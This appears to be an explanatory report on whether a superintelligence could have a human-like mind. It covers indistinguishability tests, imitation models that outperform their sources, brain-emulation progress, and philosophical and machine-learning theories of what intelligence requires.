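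A judge may ask a question that only the machine can answer reliably and still be unable to check the answer. Suppose the judge has a list of enormous numbers and asks whether each has an even or an odd number of prime factors. Nobody knows a practical way to find out without factoring the numbers, and we can assume that this is too hard for both people and the judge. A person can only guess, and is right about half the time. A machine that could factor the numbers would always be right, but to the judge both sets of answers would look like random strings of "even" and "odd".

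A judge with unlimited computing power would see the difference after a few questions, so d is large here. An ordinary judge would need a different test. They could ask for the factors and multiply them together to check, or make each number from primes they chose, so that they know the answer in advance. Neither method helps with a question whose answer nobody knows or can check.

Cryptographers call two sources computationally indistinguishable if no efficient procedure can tell them apart appreciably better than guessing. "Efficient" means roughly that the time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the input. The standard example is a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random string into a longer one that looks random. If it turns 100 random bits into 200, it can produce at most 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2²⁰⁰ possible strings. A judge who could list them all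 would almost never mistake its output for true randomness, so d is almost 1. But if the generator is secure, an efficient judge does hardly better than a coin toss. (Nobody has proved that secure generators exist, though much of cryptography relies on them.)

If no efficient judge can tell the machine from a person correctly more than 55 per cent of the time, their success rates can differ by at most 10 percentage points on any task where success can be checked efficiently. This limit doesn't apply to other tasks. A superintelligence could therefore use its full ability in front of every judge that could actually exist and remain indistinguishable from a person, but only on tasks where those judges couldn't tell success from failure.

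*Pseudointelligence* (2023) applies this idea to the evaluation of language models and concludes that claims of intelligence are meaningful only if we take the evaluator into account. Legg and Hutter would disagree. They compare intelligence with randomness, where a sequence may pass all our tests and still contain a pattern too deep for them to detect. They see this as a reason to look for better tests rather than redefine randomness as whatever passes the existing ones. The example of the factoring machine supports their view, since the machine is right more often than people are whether or not anyone can tell.

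### How an imitator can surpass everyone it learned from

So far this report has assumed that the machine is more capable than people. It's less obvious how it could become so if it learned only by imitating them. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) argued that a perfect imitator performs only as well as its source, and that superhuman results usually come from acting faster and smoothing out human inconsistencies. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) found no reason to expect pure imitation to exceed the level of the people imitated. A survey, *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), still says that an imitator isn't generally meant to outperform its expert.

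Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved a version of this limit and then found a way to avoid it. They considered a model that learns from many people and matches their combined behaviour exactly, so that in each situation its probability of making a given choice is the average of theirs. Its expected score is therefore the average of their expected scores, which can't be higher than the best of them.

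Changing how an imitative model chooses can make it better than the people it imitates. The model gives a probability to every possible next move or word, and a setting called temperature controls how it picks from them. At temperature 1, it picks each option as often as its probability indicates. Near temperature 0, it almost always picks the most probable one. Suppose that in some chess position 40 per cent of players find the best move, while the rest divide equally among six different mistakes. A model that has learned these frequencies plays the best move 40 per cent of the time at temperature 1. Near temperature 0, it plays the best move almost every time, because each mistake has a probability of only 10 per cent.

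An imitator can exceed the people it imitates by, in effect, taking a vote among them. Suppose eleven people each choose between two answers, each is right 60 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority will be right about 75 per cent of the time, and a larger group would do better still. But if they all made the same mistakes, the majority would be right only 60 per cent of the time, the same as each person alone.

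A model can outperform an expert even if it imitates only that expert. If the expert usually knows the right answer but sometimes picks at random, the right answer will still be the most common one, and a model trained on those answers will leave out the mistakes when sampled at low temperature.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with chess models trained on human games from the website Lichess. The models learned to predict the next character in a written record of the moves, without being given a view of the board or the rules. Each model was trained only on games between players rated below a cutoff of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The researchers then estimated each model's rating from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish.

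At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached roughly 1500. The one trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. The researchers think this is because stronger players' choices are less varied, and they did find less variety in the higher-rated games. They write that a player rated 1000 may be like a noisy version of one rated 1500, but that this doesn't hold for players rated 1500 and 2000.

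Lowering the temperature of the weakest model from 1 to 0.001 raised its estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per position on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the idea that the vote mainly removes occasional blunders.

A rating of 1500 is well below the ratings of the best human players. The researchers say the effect is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert. A vote can only choose among options that some of the voters already favour. *CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026) describes a newer and larger imitator that learned from more than a billion games between players rated at least 1800. It is still far weaker than chess programs that search ahead.

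### Combining what different people know

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways an imitator can surpass its sources, one of which is voting. They trained a small language model, GPT-2, on paragraphs that simulated experts wrote about a fictional world, to control exactly what each expert knew.

In one test of voting, each expert had the correct version of only 20 per cent of the facts and random errors for the rest. A model that learned from 100 such experts answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly at low temperature. On a typical question, about 20 experts agree on the right answer, while the other 80 are spread over many wrong ones. At temperature 1, the model was only about as accurate as a single expert.

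People often share misconceptions, and then a vote among them can give the wrong answer. A model trained on their writing may still do well if they write mostly about what they know. If lawyers write most of the text about law and cryptographers write most of the text about cryptography, the model will tend to learn the right answers in both fields. Abreu and colleagues found that a model could be highly accurate if it learned from enough experts who kept largely to their own subjects, even though each expert knew only a small fraction of the facts. Such a model would know more than any single person, even if it didn't beat the best specialist in any field.

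The third way is to combine facts known to different people. Suppose one expert knows who wrote a certain book, and another knows where that author was born. Neither can say where the book's author was born, but a model that has learned both facts might. This goes further than voting, because the right answer need not appear anywhere in the training data. It is also the most plausible way for an imitator to produce something new, though joining two known facts falls far short of solving problems that no expert can solve.

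These results concern only imitation. Developers usually train chatbots further by rewarding good answers. Zhang and colleagues deliberately leave out this step, so the limits they found are not limits on AI in general.

### The gain gives the imitator away

An imitator that surpasses its sources in one of these ways is also easier to distinguish from them. For example, the model that votes on behalf of eleven people is right 75 per cent of the time, while each of them is right 60 per cent of the time, so d is at least 0.15 for a judge who can check the answers. On one question, such a judge can identify the model about 57.5 per cent of the time. Over 100 independent questions, a judge who guesses "machine" when 68 or more answers are correct is right about 95 per cent of the time.

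A low temperature could give the model away even if the judge can't check how good its moves are. People vary in what they play in a given chess position, but a model near temperature 0 plays the same move almost every time, so the judge can test it by setting up the position again. At temperature 1 the model would vary as people do, but it would also make their mistakes as often as they do. It can switch between the two settings, but it has the advantage of majority voting only at the low temperature, where it behaves less like the people it learned from.

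## Thought experiments about human minds made faster, larger or better

An imitator that learns from records of human behaviour copies only the behaviour. A brain emulation would also copy the processes that produce it, so its inner workings would be human-like from the start. Several philosophers and futurists have asked whether such an emulation could become superhuman and still be a human kind of mind.

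### A chemist who runs a thousand times faster

Suppose engineers emulate a chemist's brain and run the emulation 1,000 times faster than the original. The emulation lives through a year in about 8 hours and 46 minutes, and through a 40-year career in about two weeks. It has the chemist's memories, temper and habits of thought.

In Turing's imitation game, the emulation could pass for an ordinary chemist by waiting before it answers. In the ten seconds a person might take to reply, it has the equivalent of nearly three hours to think. A five-minute conversation gives it about three and a half days, so it would seem unusually well prepared to the judge.

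Bostrom's *Superintelligence* counts this emulation as a speed superintelligence, which can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. In a passage quoted in *From HLAI to Superintelligence*, he calculates that an emulation running 10,000 times faster than a brain could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

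Bostrom also describes two other forms of superintelligence. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing system. According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 5*, a quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that people can't do in practice. Bostrom thinks any of the three could eventually build the other two, so in the long run they could achieve the same things.

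A thousand copies of the chemist working together would be a small step towards the collective form. They could test a thousand candidate drugs in parallel, but they might all get stuck on a problem that needs a single new idea, since they think alike. Each copy would have a human mind, but it is less clear that the group would have a mind at all, so its achievements don't provide an example of a human mind with superhuman abilities.

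The fast chemist is a better candidate, if speed counts as intelligence. Chalmers treats the two as independent, so for him the emulation is as intelligent as the chemist. But if level of intelligence is how well a system achieves its goals, speed raises it on any task with a deadline. In a one-hour exam, the emulation has 1,000 hours to think. On a task with no deadline, its only advantage is that it can fit in more years of thought than a person lives. It would gain more in mathematics than in chemistry, because it would have to wait six weeks of its own time for a reaction that takes an hour in the laboratory.

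### Vinge's dog

The science fiction writer and mathematician Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, doubted that speed alone would do much to improve a mind. He imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of dog life would produce any human insight. Presumably it wouldn't; the dog would never learn, for example, that there are infinitely many primes. Vinge thought the dog's mind might do better if someone cleverly rewired it first. He called a fast mind of human quality "weakly" superhuman and thought that a "strongly" superhuman one would be profoundly different.

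The example shows that speed doesn't help every mind reach every insight, but it doesn't show that people are limited in the way dogs are. People write things down, build instruments and teach one another, so their knowledge accumulates. Shanahan (2012) points out in *Satori Before Singularity* that humans went from the Stone Age to sending robots to Mars with little evidence of any change in the genetic blueprint of their brains. A thousand years of human life can therefore produce insights that nobody had at the start.

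That progress took whole societies, though, and a fast chemist working alone might run out of ideas. A fairer comparison is a society of fast emulations, which Shanahan imagines in a virtual world with no shortage of food, energy or materials. He accepts that such a society might advance very quickly, but asks whether it would eventually reach a limit that only a different kind of mind could pass.

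### Why a better copy is not a cleverer one

If speed is not enough, the emulation itself has to become more intelligent. Chalmers explains why this is hard. He calls a method of producing intelligence "extendible" if engineers can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Machine learning is probably extendible, because a better learning algorithm or more training tends to produce a more capable system. Brain emulation is not obviously extendible. Suppose the first emulation of the chemist keeps forgetting the names of solvents, and the second corrects this. The second is a more accurate copy, but even a perfect copy would be only as intelligent as the chemist.

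Chalmers compares emulation with biological reproduction, the usual way of making human-level intelligence. Nobody knows how to improve reproduction so that it yields geniuses. An emulation project could copy a genius's brain, but the result would still fall within the human range. To exceed that range, engineers would have to change the design of the copied brain or use what they learned from emulations to build something else.

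A small change might be enough to exceed every human who has lived. When Drew McDermott objected that no method can be extended without limit, Chalmers replied that going from human level to just above it needs only a limited extension. Emulating the cleverest person alive and slightly improving the emulation would produce a mind more intelligent than any human's but very similar to a human mind.

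How far such improvements could go depends on how much a brain has to change to become much more capable. In a remark collected at organism.earth, Bostrom says that a dumb and a clever person have "nearly indistinguishable minds", although the gap between them looks large to us. If slight differences between brains separate an average physicist from Einstein, further slight differences might produce someone well beyond Einstein. But Chalmers mentions another possibility, which he finds less plausible, that human brains are at a local maximum, so that every small change would make the mind worse and only a very different design would do better.

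### How much change leaves a mind human

The economist Robin Hanson describes a society in which minds hardly change. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he assumes that engineers learn to copy brains before they understand them well enough to redesign them. They can adjust only a few settings, much as drugs alter mood or attention. The emulated workers, or "ems", therefore remember human lives, make friends and compete for status.

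The ems' economy is superhuman because of speed, copying and selection. Hanson guesses that a typical em runs about a thousand times faster than a person, and that most ems are copies of fewer than a thousand exceptionally productive people. A busy em can make a copy of itself to do a few hours' work, after which the copy ends or retires. Hanson also expects minds to become less flexible with experience, so older ems lose out to younger ones. This would limit what the fast chemist could achieve alone, since a mind running at 1,000 times human speed gains a century of experience in about five weeks.

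Ems might come to seem less like people even without any redesign. An em who has met dozens of exact copies of herself, and seen some of them end, may think about death in a way no human does now, and an interrogator who asked about it could notice.

Now suppose engineers can redesign the chemist's mind. They enlarge her working memory from about seven items to fifty, so she can hold a long argument in her head without notes. She would presumably still seem human, though with a remarkable memory. They then let her follow twenty conversations at once, remove her need for sleep, and give her an intuitive grasp of shapes in ten dimensions. Each change may seem too small to stop her being human, but together they might be enough. A gradual change can still be a real one, as when a child becomes an adult without crossing a sharp boundary.

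Chalmers points out that in the near term, people with enhanced brains will all count as human, so in one sense their intelligence can't be greater than human. If the chemist is human and can hold fifty items in mind, then some human can hold fifty items in mind. He avoids this problem by defining the human level as what humans can do now. The enhanced chemist can then be human and still exceed the human level, because that level is set by people today.

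In *Humanity's End* (2010), the philosopher Nicholas Agar argues that people could lose their humanity through "radical" enhancement, which raises their abilities far beyond what is currently possible for humans. This is partly because experiences that humans rightly value might have no value for the beings they become. On this view, the size of the chemist's memory matters less than how it affects her life. She has changed less if she still enjoys dinner with her old friends than if their conversation now bores her as much as a toddler's would.

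### Whether a better mind must be a different kind of mind

The physicist David Deutsch denies that the chemist would need any redesign. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to create and understand an explanation of anything that can be explained. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Given enough time and memory, a universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run.
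2. Similarly, a mind that can create explanations at all can, given enough time and memory, understand anything that can be explained.
3. People can create explanations.
4. Therefore a superintelligence could exceed people only in speed, memory and what it happens to know.

Deutsch thinks people can make up for all these differences with technology, so he sees no room for a mind as far above ours as ours is above a dog's. Vinge's example doesn't refute him, because Deutsch thinks dogs can't create explanations, and making a dog's mind faster wouldn't give it that ability.

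The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which doesn't follow from the first. Like the man in Searle's Chinese room, a person with unlimited time and paper could carry out every step of a superintelligence's program and still not understand the theory it produced. Deutsch therefore needs a further claim about understanding. The best evidence for it is that people have come to understand things, such as quantum mechanics, that were of no use to their ancestors. But this evidence is one-sided, because we might not recognise explanations that we can't grasp.

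The philosopher Colin McGinn believes the problem of consciousness is an example. As Shanahan reports, he holds that some natural property of the brain explains consciousness, but that human minds can't form the concept of that property. If so, a person could think about the problem for a million years without solving it, and premise 2 would be false. Nobody has shown that McGinn is right, and a long failure to solve a problem is weak evidence that it can't be solved.

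Even if Deutsch is right about what people can understand in principle, they may differ greatly in what they can do. A mind that finds a proof in an afternoon achieves more than one that would need 10,000 years and dies after 80. Chalmers makes a similar point against another critic, Selmer Bringsjord, who argued from the theory of computation that AI can't exceed human level. Chalmers replies that mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein may all belong to the same class of computing systems, yet they differ enormously in intelligence. Deutsch would put the mice and apes in a separate group, but the reply still applies to differences among people.

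Deutsch's view also gives less support to the idea of a human-like superintelligence than it seems to. It implies that a superintelligence would be a person in the sense that it could create explanations, but an alien with no body, friends or sense of humour could be a person in that sense too.

Shanahan argues that a truly better mind might lack something basic to ours. He looks for a human limitation that would remain if minds were made faster, larger or more numerous, and proposes the division between subject and object. Anyone who can distinguish how things seem from how they are can come to suspect, as Descartes did, that everything might be an illusion except their own thinking. They then picture themselves as an inner self, cut off from the world, and get stuck on questions such as what consciousness is or whether they would survive having their mind uploaded to a computer. Shanahan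 thinks we evolved to picture ourselves this way because our brains developed to protect individual organisms. Any artificial mind based on the human blueprint, including the fast chemist, would do the same.

To show that a mind could do without it, Shanahan adapts an example from the philosopher John Campbell, in which intelligent creatures regularly split in two and merge with one another, passing on their memories each time. Between these events they have enough time to follow a train of thought. They could do science and wonder whether their senses deceive them. But they would more naturally conclude "there is thought" than Descartes's "I think", because no lasting "I" does the thinking. Shanahan suggests that this way of life would be easier for digital minds, which can copy and combine memories, than for animals.

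If Shanahan is right, a mind could be better than ours in a way that makes it very unlike ours. But his case depends on the disputed philosophical view that questions about the self are confusions to escape. McGinn thinks they have answers that we can't reach. Deutsch could say that people escape from confusions all the time by finding better explanations, and Shanahan allows that a few people may have overcome this one after decades of mental training.

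Shanahan also says that the change isn't tied to a particular level of intelligence. A machine with only human-level intelligence might lose the sense of a separate self, and a machine might become superintelligent while keeping it. His example therefore describes one way minds could differ in kind at any level of intelligence, but it doesn't show that a mind must become less human as it becomes more capable.

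### Being fully human without being merely human

The question of which limits the chemist could lose and still be human is similar to one the philosopher Thomas Morris faced in theology. Traditional Christian doctrine holds that Jesus was both fully God and fully human. Critics call this a contradiction, because God knows everything and no human does. In *The Logic of God Incarnate* (1986), Morris argues that the idea of an omniscient human being is coherent.

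Morris distinguishes the common properties of humans, which most or all humans have, from the essential ones, which nothing could lack and still be human. Every human so far was born on or near the Earth, but a child born on Mars would be human too, so this property is common but not essential. He suggests that the same may be true of not knowing everything.

He then distinguishes being fully human from being merely human. Someone is fully human if they have all the essential human properties, and merely human if they are also nothing more than human and so have the usual limits. No one who is merely human is omniscient, but it doesn't follow that no one who is fully human could be.

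The same distinction weakens the claim that a superintelligence does things no human can do. Strictly, it does things no mere human can do. Every human so far has had a small working memory, for example, but this may be no more essential to being human than being born near the Earth. If so, the enhanced chemist is fully human but not merely human, and the idea of a mind that is human in kind and superhuman in level is coherent.

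She would still stand out from other people whenever she used her full abilities. Morris's distinction therefore supports the claim that a superintelligence could have a human mind, but not the claim that nobody could tell the difference.

The main criticism of Morris is that he gives no independent way to tell which human limits are essential and which are merely common. Observation can't settle it, because every human we have observed would have these limits in either case. If a defender may reclassify any limit that doesn't fit the view as merely common, "fully human" loses most of its meaning. An omniscient being would never learn anything, be surprised, or have to trust anyone's word. Many people would say a life without these things is not a human life, and some theories treat our limits as the source of human thinking.

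Morris can reply that the critic, who says that omniscience contradicts being human, has made the stronger claim and must show that ignorance is essential to being human. This is a fair defence of coherence, but it gives no positive reason to think such a being is possible. It is also more convincing for a large working memory than for omniscience, because omniscience makes it harder to see what would remain of a human life.

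Morris also proposes that Jesus had two minds. The divine mind knew everything, including all that the human mind was thinking, while the human mind had only limited access to the divine one. Engineers could similarly build a superintelligence that runs an emulation of an ordinary person inside itself, follows all its thoughts, and lets it give the answers. The emulation's arithmetic mistakes would be genuine, unlike those of a machine that calculates the right total and then changes a digit.

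A judge who only talked to this system would be talking to a human mind, because the emulation has one. But the emulation is no more capable than the person it copies, and the superintelligence around it need not be human-like. Critics of Morris object that two minds amount to two persons, and a similar objection applies here. The system as a whole is superintelligent and contains a human mind, but no single mind in it is both human and superintelligent.

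### How close anyone is to emulating a brain

The fast chemist and Hanson's ems are copies of human minds, and nobody has yet copied one. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) surveys the field and distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to match a system's outputs, while an emulation matches them by reproducing the causes inside the system, at some chosen level of detail.

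Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, the model would probably invent one, whereas an emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

To emulate a brain, researchers need a map of its wiring, recordings of its activity, and a model that combines them. The table shows what Zanichelli and colleagues report, with neuron counts rounded.

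| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map in 2025 | Most advanced models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | 300 | Complete, for several individuals | 136 neurons steer a simulated body towards a chemical |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Images of the whole brain, with checking still under way | Particular circuits, such as those that control eye movements |
| Adult fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete | Nearly the whole brain, tested on feeding and grooming |
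| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain | Detailed models of pieces of cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre, with 104 neurons fully checked | Human-scale runs with simplified neurons, as tests of feasibility |

Nobody had recorded more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once, even in the worm. This matters because a wiring map leaves out much of what researchers need to model a brain. The neuroscientist Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that the map gives the number of connections between two neurons, but not their exact strength, their delays or the electrical properties of each cell. Researchers have to guess these or fit them to data.

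The fly model in the table, by Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024), made mostly accurate predictions from simple assumptions. It contains more than 127,000 neurons, all with the same electrical properties, and the researchers adjusted only one number, which sets the strength of every connection. They stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, for instance, and checked whether activity reached the neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts. They compared the model's predictions with recordings from living flies, and with what flies did when researchers switched particular neurons on or off. The model was right in 91 per cent of 164 cases.

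This is good evidence that wiring accounts for much of how these circuits work. But the cases mostly concern two well-studied behaviours, and the model has no body. It also treats neurons as silent until something stimulates them and leaves out most of the chemical signals that change how neurons respond. (Shiu is also one of the survey's five authors.)

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems demonstrated a simulated fly brain connected to a simulated body, which walked and groomed itself. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) reports that the simulated fly can't form memories, because its connections never change. The article also gives the accuracy of the fly's behaviour as 91 per cent, but that figure seems to come from tests of Shiu's model, which had no simulated body.

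More demonstrations followed in September, when researchers released a map of a male fly's whole central nervous system, including the nerve cord, which carries signals between brain and body. One popular video showed a virtual fly playing the game Beat Saber. According to Mineault, the fly was trained on a single track, couldn't play others, and made little use of what it saw. In other projects, a flexible program trained on top of the wiring produced much of the behavior, and Mineault concludes that nobody has uploaded a fly.

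Tuthill and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, showed that lifelike movement can be misleading. They connected the wiring of a worm, which has no legs, to a simulated fly's body. They then used rewards to train an artificial neural network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. The simulated fly walked very much like a real one. Since no worm's nervous system controls a fly, they could learn nothing from the walking about how either animal works. A model can therefore move much like an animal without resembling it internally, even when the model is built from a real animal's wiring.

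A better check compares activity inside the model with activity inside the animal. *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (Xu, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes an attempt by Mason McGill and colleagues at the Janelia Research Campus. They connected each of a simulated fly's 96 leg muscles to the motor neurons that control it, and thousands of bristles and other sensors to the neurons that carry their signals. When they cued the fly to walk left or right, neurons running from the brain to the nerve cord became active in patterns like those in living flies. Directly activating these neurons made the simulated fly turn.

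A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the website for Zanichelli and colleagues' survey, estimates that simulating a human brain in real time would take about 10¹⁹ operations per second. If the computation needed rises in proportion to speed, the chemist running 1,000 times faster would need about 10²². The main barrier, however, is a shortage of good experimental data, according to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), which suggests that emulations of brains with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade. The Allen Institute, a research organisation where one of the survey's authors is a scientist, expects a human emulation to take a few decades.

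## Theories of what kind of mind high intelligence needs

A brain emulation would have a human-like mind because it would copy one. Machines of some other design seem likely to become superintelligent first, and they would have no such direct reason to resemble us. They might still resemble us if high intelligence requires certain human features, or if anything that learns about our world ends up representing it as we do. Some researchers instead think that human features are by-products of human limits, or even that they make machines less capable.

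### Bodies, needs and relevance

Dreyfus's claim that machines without bodies and needs will never match us rests on the problem of relevance. Suppose a man comes home and smells gas. He knows thousands of facts about his kitchen, such as the colour of the tiles, and hardly any of them matter now. Because he wants to stay alive and knows how to open a window, he notices the window and ignores the tiles, without checking each fact in turn. To work out which facts on a long list apply, a program would need further facts about relevance, then rules for applying those, with no obvious end.

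In *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen used a related argument against Chalmers's route to superintelligence. He held that intelligence depends on a rich exchange between a body's senses, its movements and the world, so a program that rewrote its own code in isolation would have nothing outside itself to test the changes against. Heylighen expected superhuman intelligence to come instead from a network of people, computers and other technology.

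Language models have since weakened Dreyfus's claim. A model that has never smelled anything can advise the man to open the windows, leave the light switches alone and get out. It probably learned what matters from sentences written by people with bodies and needs, but this still means a machine can have the ability without having a body.

The claim is more plausible for physical skill. Schwitzgebel (2026) notes in *AI and Consciousness* that grasping with five fingers and moving over uneven ground have proved very hard to engineer. He thinks a frog's bodily intelligence may be far more complex than a language model's output, even though the output seems complex. Heylighen is also right that a machine must get information about the world from somewhere, but telescopes, laboratory robots and software tests can provide it, and none of these is much like a human body.

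### Causal models and learning from few examples

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) proposed a different list of ingredients, drawn from research on how children learn. They contrasted two views of intelligence. In the first, a learner finds patterns that predict the right answer. In the second, it builds models of what causes what and uses them to explain events, imagine alternatives and plan.

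Infants have the beginnings of such models. They expect objects to be solid and to keep existing when out of sight, and they understand that other people have goals. A child who watches an expert play an unfamiliar video game can therefore work out which objects are good and which are dangerous before touching the controls. People also build new concepts from parts they already have, and get better at learning as they go. Lake and colleagues argued that these abilities explain how people learn so much from so few examples.

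The neural networks of the time learned far more slowly. A DeepMind program that played Atari video games practised each game for about 924 hours, while the human testers had about two. Some later programs have closed much of this gap. In 2021 the program EfficientZero exceeded the testers' level on the median game in a set of 26, after two hours of play on each. It did so partly by learning a model of each game and planning with it, which supports the emphasis on models. But it learned the model from scratch, without an infant's expectations about objects and people.

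Language models can also learn a made-up word or a new kind of puzzle from a few examples, but only after training on a very large amount of text. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, calculates that the text used to train GPT-3, an early large language model, would take over 5,000 years to speak aloud without a break. He also suggests that evolution gave people something like this training. It is therefore unclear how much data a fair comparison should count for humans.

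Whether high intelligence requires the proposed ingredients depends on how specifically we describe them. A system that pursues goals has to predict what its actions will do, so it almost certainly needs some kind of causal knowledge. But it may not need a child's understanding of physics, in which solid objects move along smooth paths, and a machine that designs quantum devices might do better without it.

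Lake and colleagues call it "perfectly reasonable" to build AI that isn't modelled on people, and they say their article has little bearing on such work.

### How lifting a limit changes the best strategy

Griffiths reverses the usual order of explanation. He asks why people learn quickly, divide problems into parts and teach one another, and answers that three limits force them to:

- **Time.** Someone who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would not have survived to see them all. Even a long life provides less than a million hours of experience. People therefore need good inductive biases, which are whatever a learner relies on, apart from the data, to reach a conclusion.
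- **Computation.** Each person has one brain of fixed capacity, so they look for methods that save effort, such as setting subgoals and reusing old solutions.
- **Communication.** Nobody can copy the contents of one brain into another, so people rely on language, teaching and writing.

Machines can escape all three limits because a developer can collect more data, buy more computers and copy what one system has learned into another. Griffiths remarks that being destroyed may not be a bad outcome for a system that can pass its data on to another copy of itself.

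His main example is the Rubik's cube. The fastest human solvers need around 50 moves. They memorise up to a few hundred short sequences and work through subgoals, such as completing one side first. Mathematicians have shown that 20 moves are always enough, but the shortest solutions follow no simple pattern that a person could learn.

The human approach of working through subgoals stops being useful when a computer can store the best next move for every position in a table. This is possible for the smaller 2×2×2 cube, which has 3,674,160 positions, each solvable in at most 11 moves. There are only nine possible moves, so each entry takes four bits and the whole table takes about 1.8 megabytes. The computer then solves the cube by looking up one move after another, without using subgoals.

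Now compare this with a person whose method takes 25 moves and 20 memorised sequences. Suppose that storing one item costs as much effort as making k moves, so that

total cost = number of moves + k × number of stored items.

| | Moves | Stored items | Total cost when k = 0.1 | Total cost when k = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences and subgoals | 25 | 20 | 27 | about 25 |
| Complete table | 11 at most | 3,674,160 | about 367,000 | about 15 |

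The sequences are far better for a person, who finds memorising hard, but the table is better once k falls below about 0.000004. The intelligent way to solve the cube therefore depends on how hard memorising is, even when the cube and the goal stay the same.

Griffiths uses a more general version of this calculation, which he calls rational metareasoning. An agent should choose the line of thought with the best expected result after subtracting a penalty for the time and computation it uses. Two agents with the same goals but different penalties will therefore think differently, even if both choose perfectly.

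This is a good reason to expect a superintelligence to think unlike us, but it would still have limits. The full-size cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions, and a complete table would fill some 27 million one-terabyte drives, so programs combine smaller tables with search. A machine that could store the full table would have the same problem with the 4×4×4 cube, which has about 7 × 10⁴⁵ positions. Any machine, however capable, will meet problems too large to solve by brute force and will need shortcuts for them, though these may differ from ours.

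Machines can also pick up habits from people without sharing the limits that produced them. Language models often split problems into steps, having learned from text by people who do so. Griffiths adds that some machines will face limits like ours. A distant space probe with little power and a slow link to Earth would have to learn from sparse data, limit its computation and make its own decisions. On his account, a machine resembles us to the extent that it shares our constraints, whatever its level of intelligence.

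### Whether human example holds machines back

In his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton described a pattern he saw repeated over 70 years of AI research. Researchers built their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helped at first. Progress then stalled, and the breakthrough came from a general method that made better use of growing computer power. In chess, programs that searched deeply beat those designed around human understanding of the game. In speech recognition, programs that learned statistically from data beat those built on hand-written knowledge of words and the vocal tract.

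Sutton's best argument is that computation gets cheaper every year, while the insight a researcher builds into a program doesn't improve. Griffiths likewise observes that getting more data is often easier and more successful than engineering good inductive biases.

Language models fit this lesson only in part. They use enormous amounts of computation and contain few hand-written rules, but they learn from what people have written. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Sutton extend the criticism to human data. A machine trained to reason like the people of 1,000 years ago, they write, might have explained physical events in theistic terms, and one trained on the reasoning of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. To go beyond what it was taught, either machine would have had to make predictions, run experiments and learn from the results. They see no reason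 to think present human reasoning is free of similar errors.

"Welcome to the Era of Experience", by David Silver and Richard Sutton, proposes that machines should learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions, measured by signals such as exam results or a patient's heart rate. One of its examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then produced some 100 million more by trial and error. The Go program AlphaGo Zero had already surpassed its predecessors without learning from any human games.

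Developers had adopted much of this approach by 2026. The leading language models first learned from human text and then practised on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. Early that year Silver left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a company that aims to rely much more heavily on experience.

The mixture of methods suggests that human examples are useful as well as limiting. A machine that began by typing random symbols would almost never produce a valid proof, so it would get almost no reward to learn from. Training on human text first makes it capable enough to learn from practice. People also have to judge results that can't be checked automatically, such as comforting advice.

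Successful learners start with assumptions. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) gives the example of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The networks that first classified it well had a structure chosen to suit natural images. Sutton could accept this, since the structure is very general and encodes nothing about cats or cars.

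If Silver and Sutton are right, machines should become less like people as they learn more from practice and less from imitation. But a machine that learns without human examples might still arrive at human-like ideas if there are only a few good ideas to find.

### Whether different learners come to represent the world alike

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that vision models and language models are approaching a shared statistical model of reality, which it compares to Plato's realm of ideal forms. A neural network turns each picture or sentence into a long list of numbers, called its representation, and inputs that the network treats as similar get similar lists. Huh and colleagues found that as vision models and language models get larger, they increasingly agree on which things are similar, even though one learns from images and the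 other from text.

One of their explanations is that a model has to handle more tasks as it grows, and fewer representations are good enough for all of them. They also describe where the process might end. In the final representation, the closeness of two events a and b would match their pointwise mutual information,

PMI(a, b) = log( P(a, b) / [P(a) × P(b)] ),

which compares how often the events occur together with how often they would by chance. Suppose umbrellas appear in 10 per cent of scenes, rain in 10 per cent, and both in 5 per cent. By chance they would coincide in only 1 per cent, so they occur together five times as often as chance predicts, and their PMI is log 5. Photographs and stories both come from a world in which this is so, and a good learner could discover it from either.

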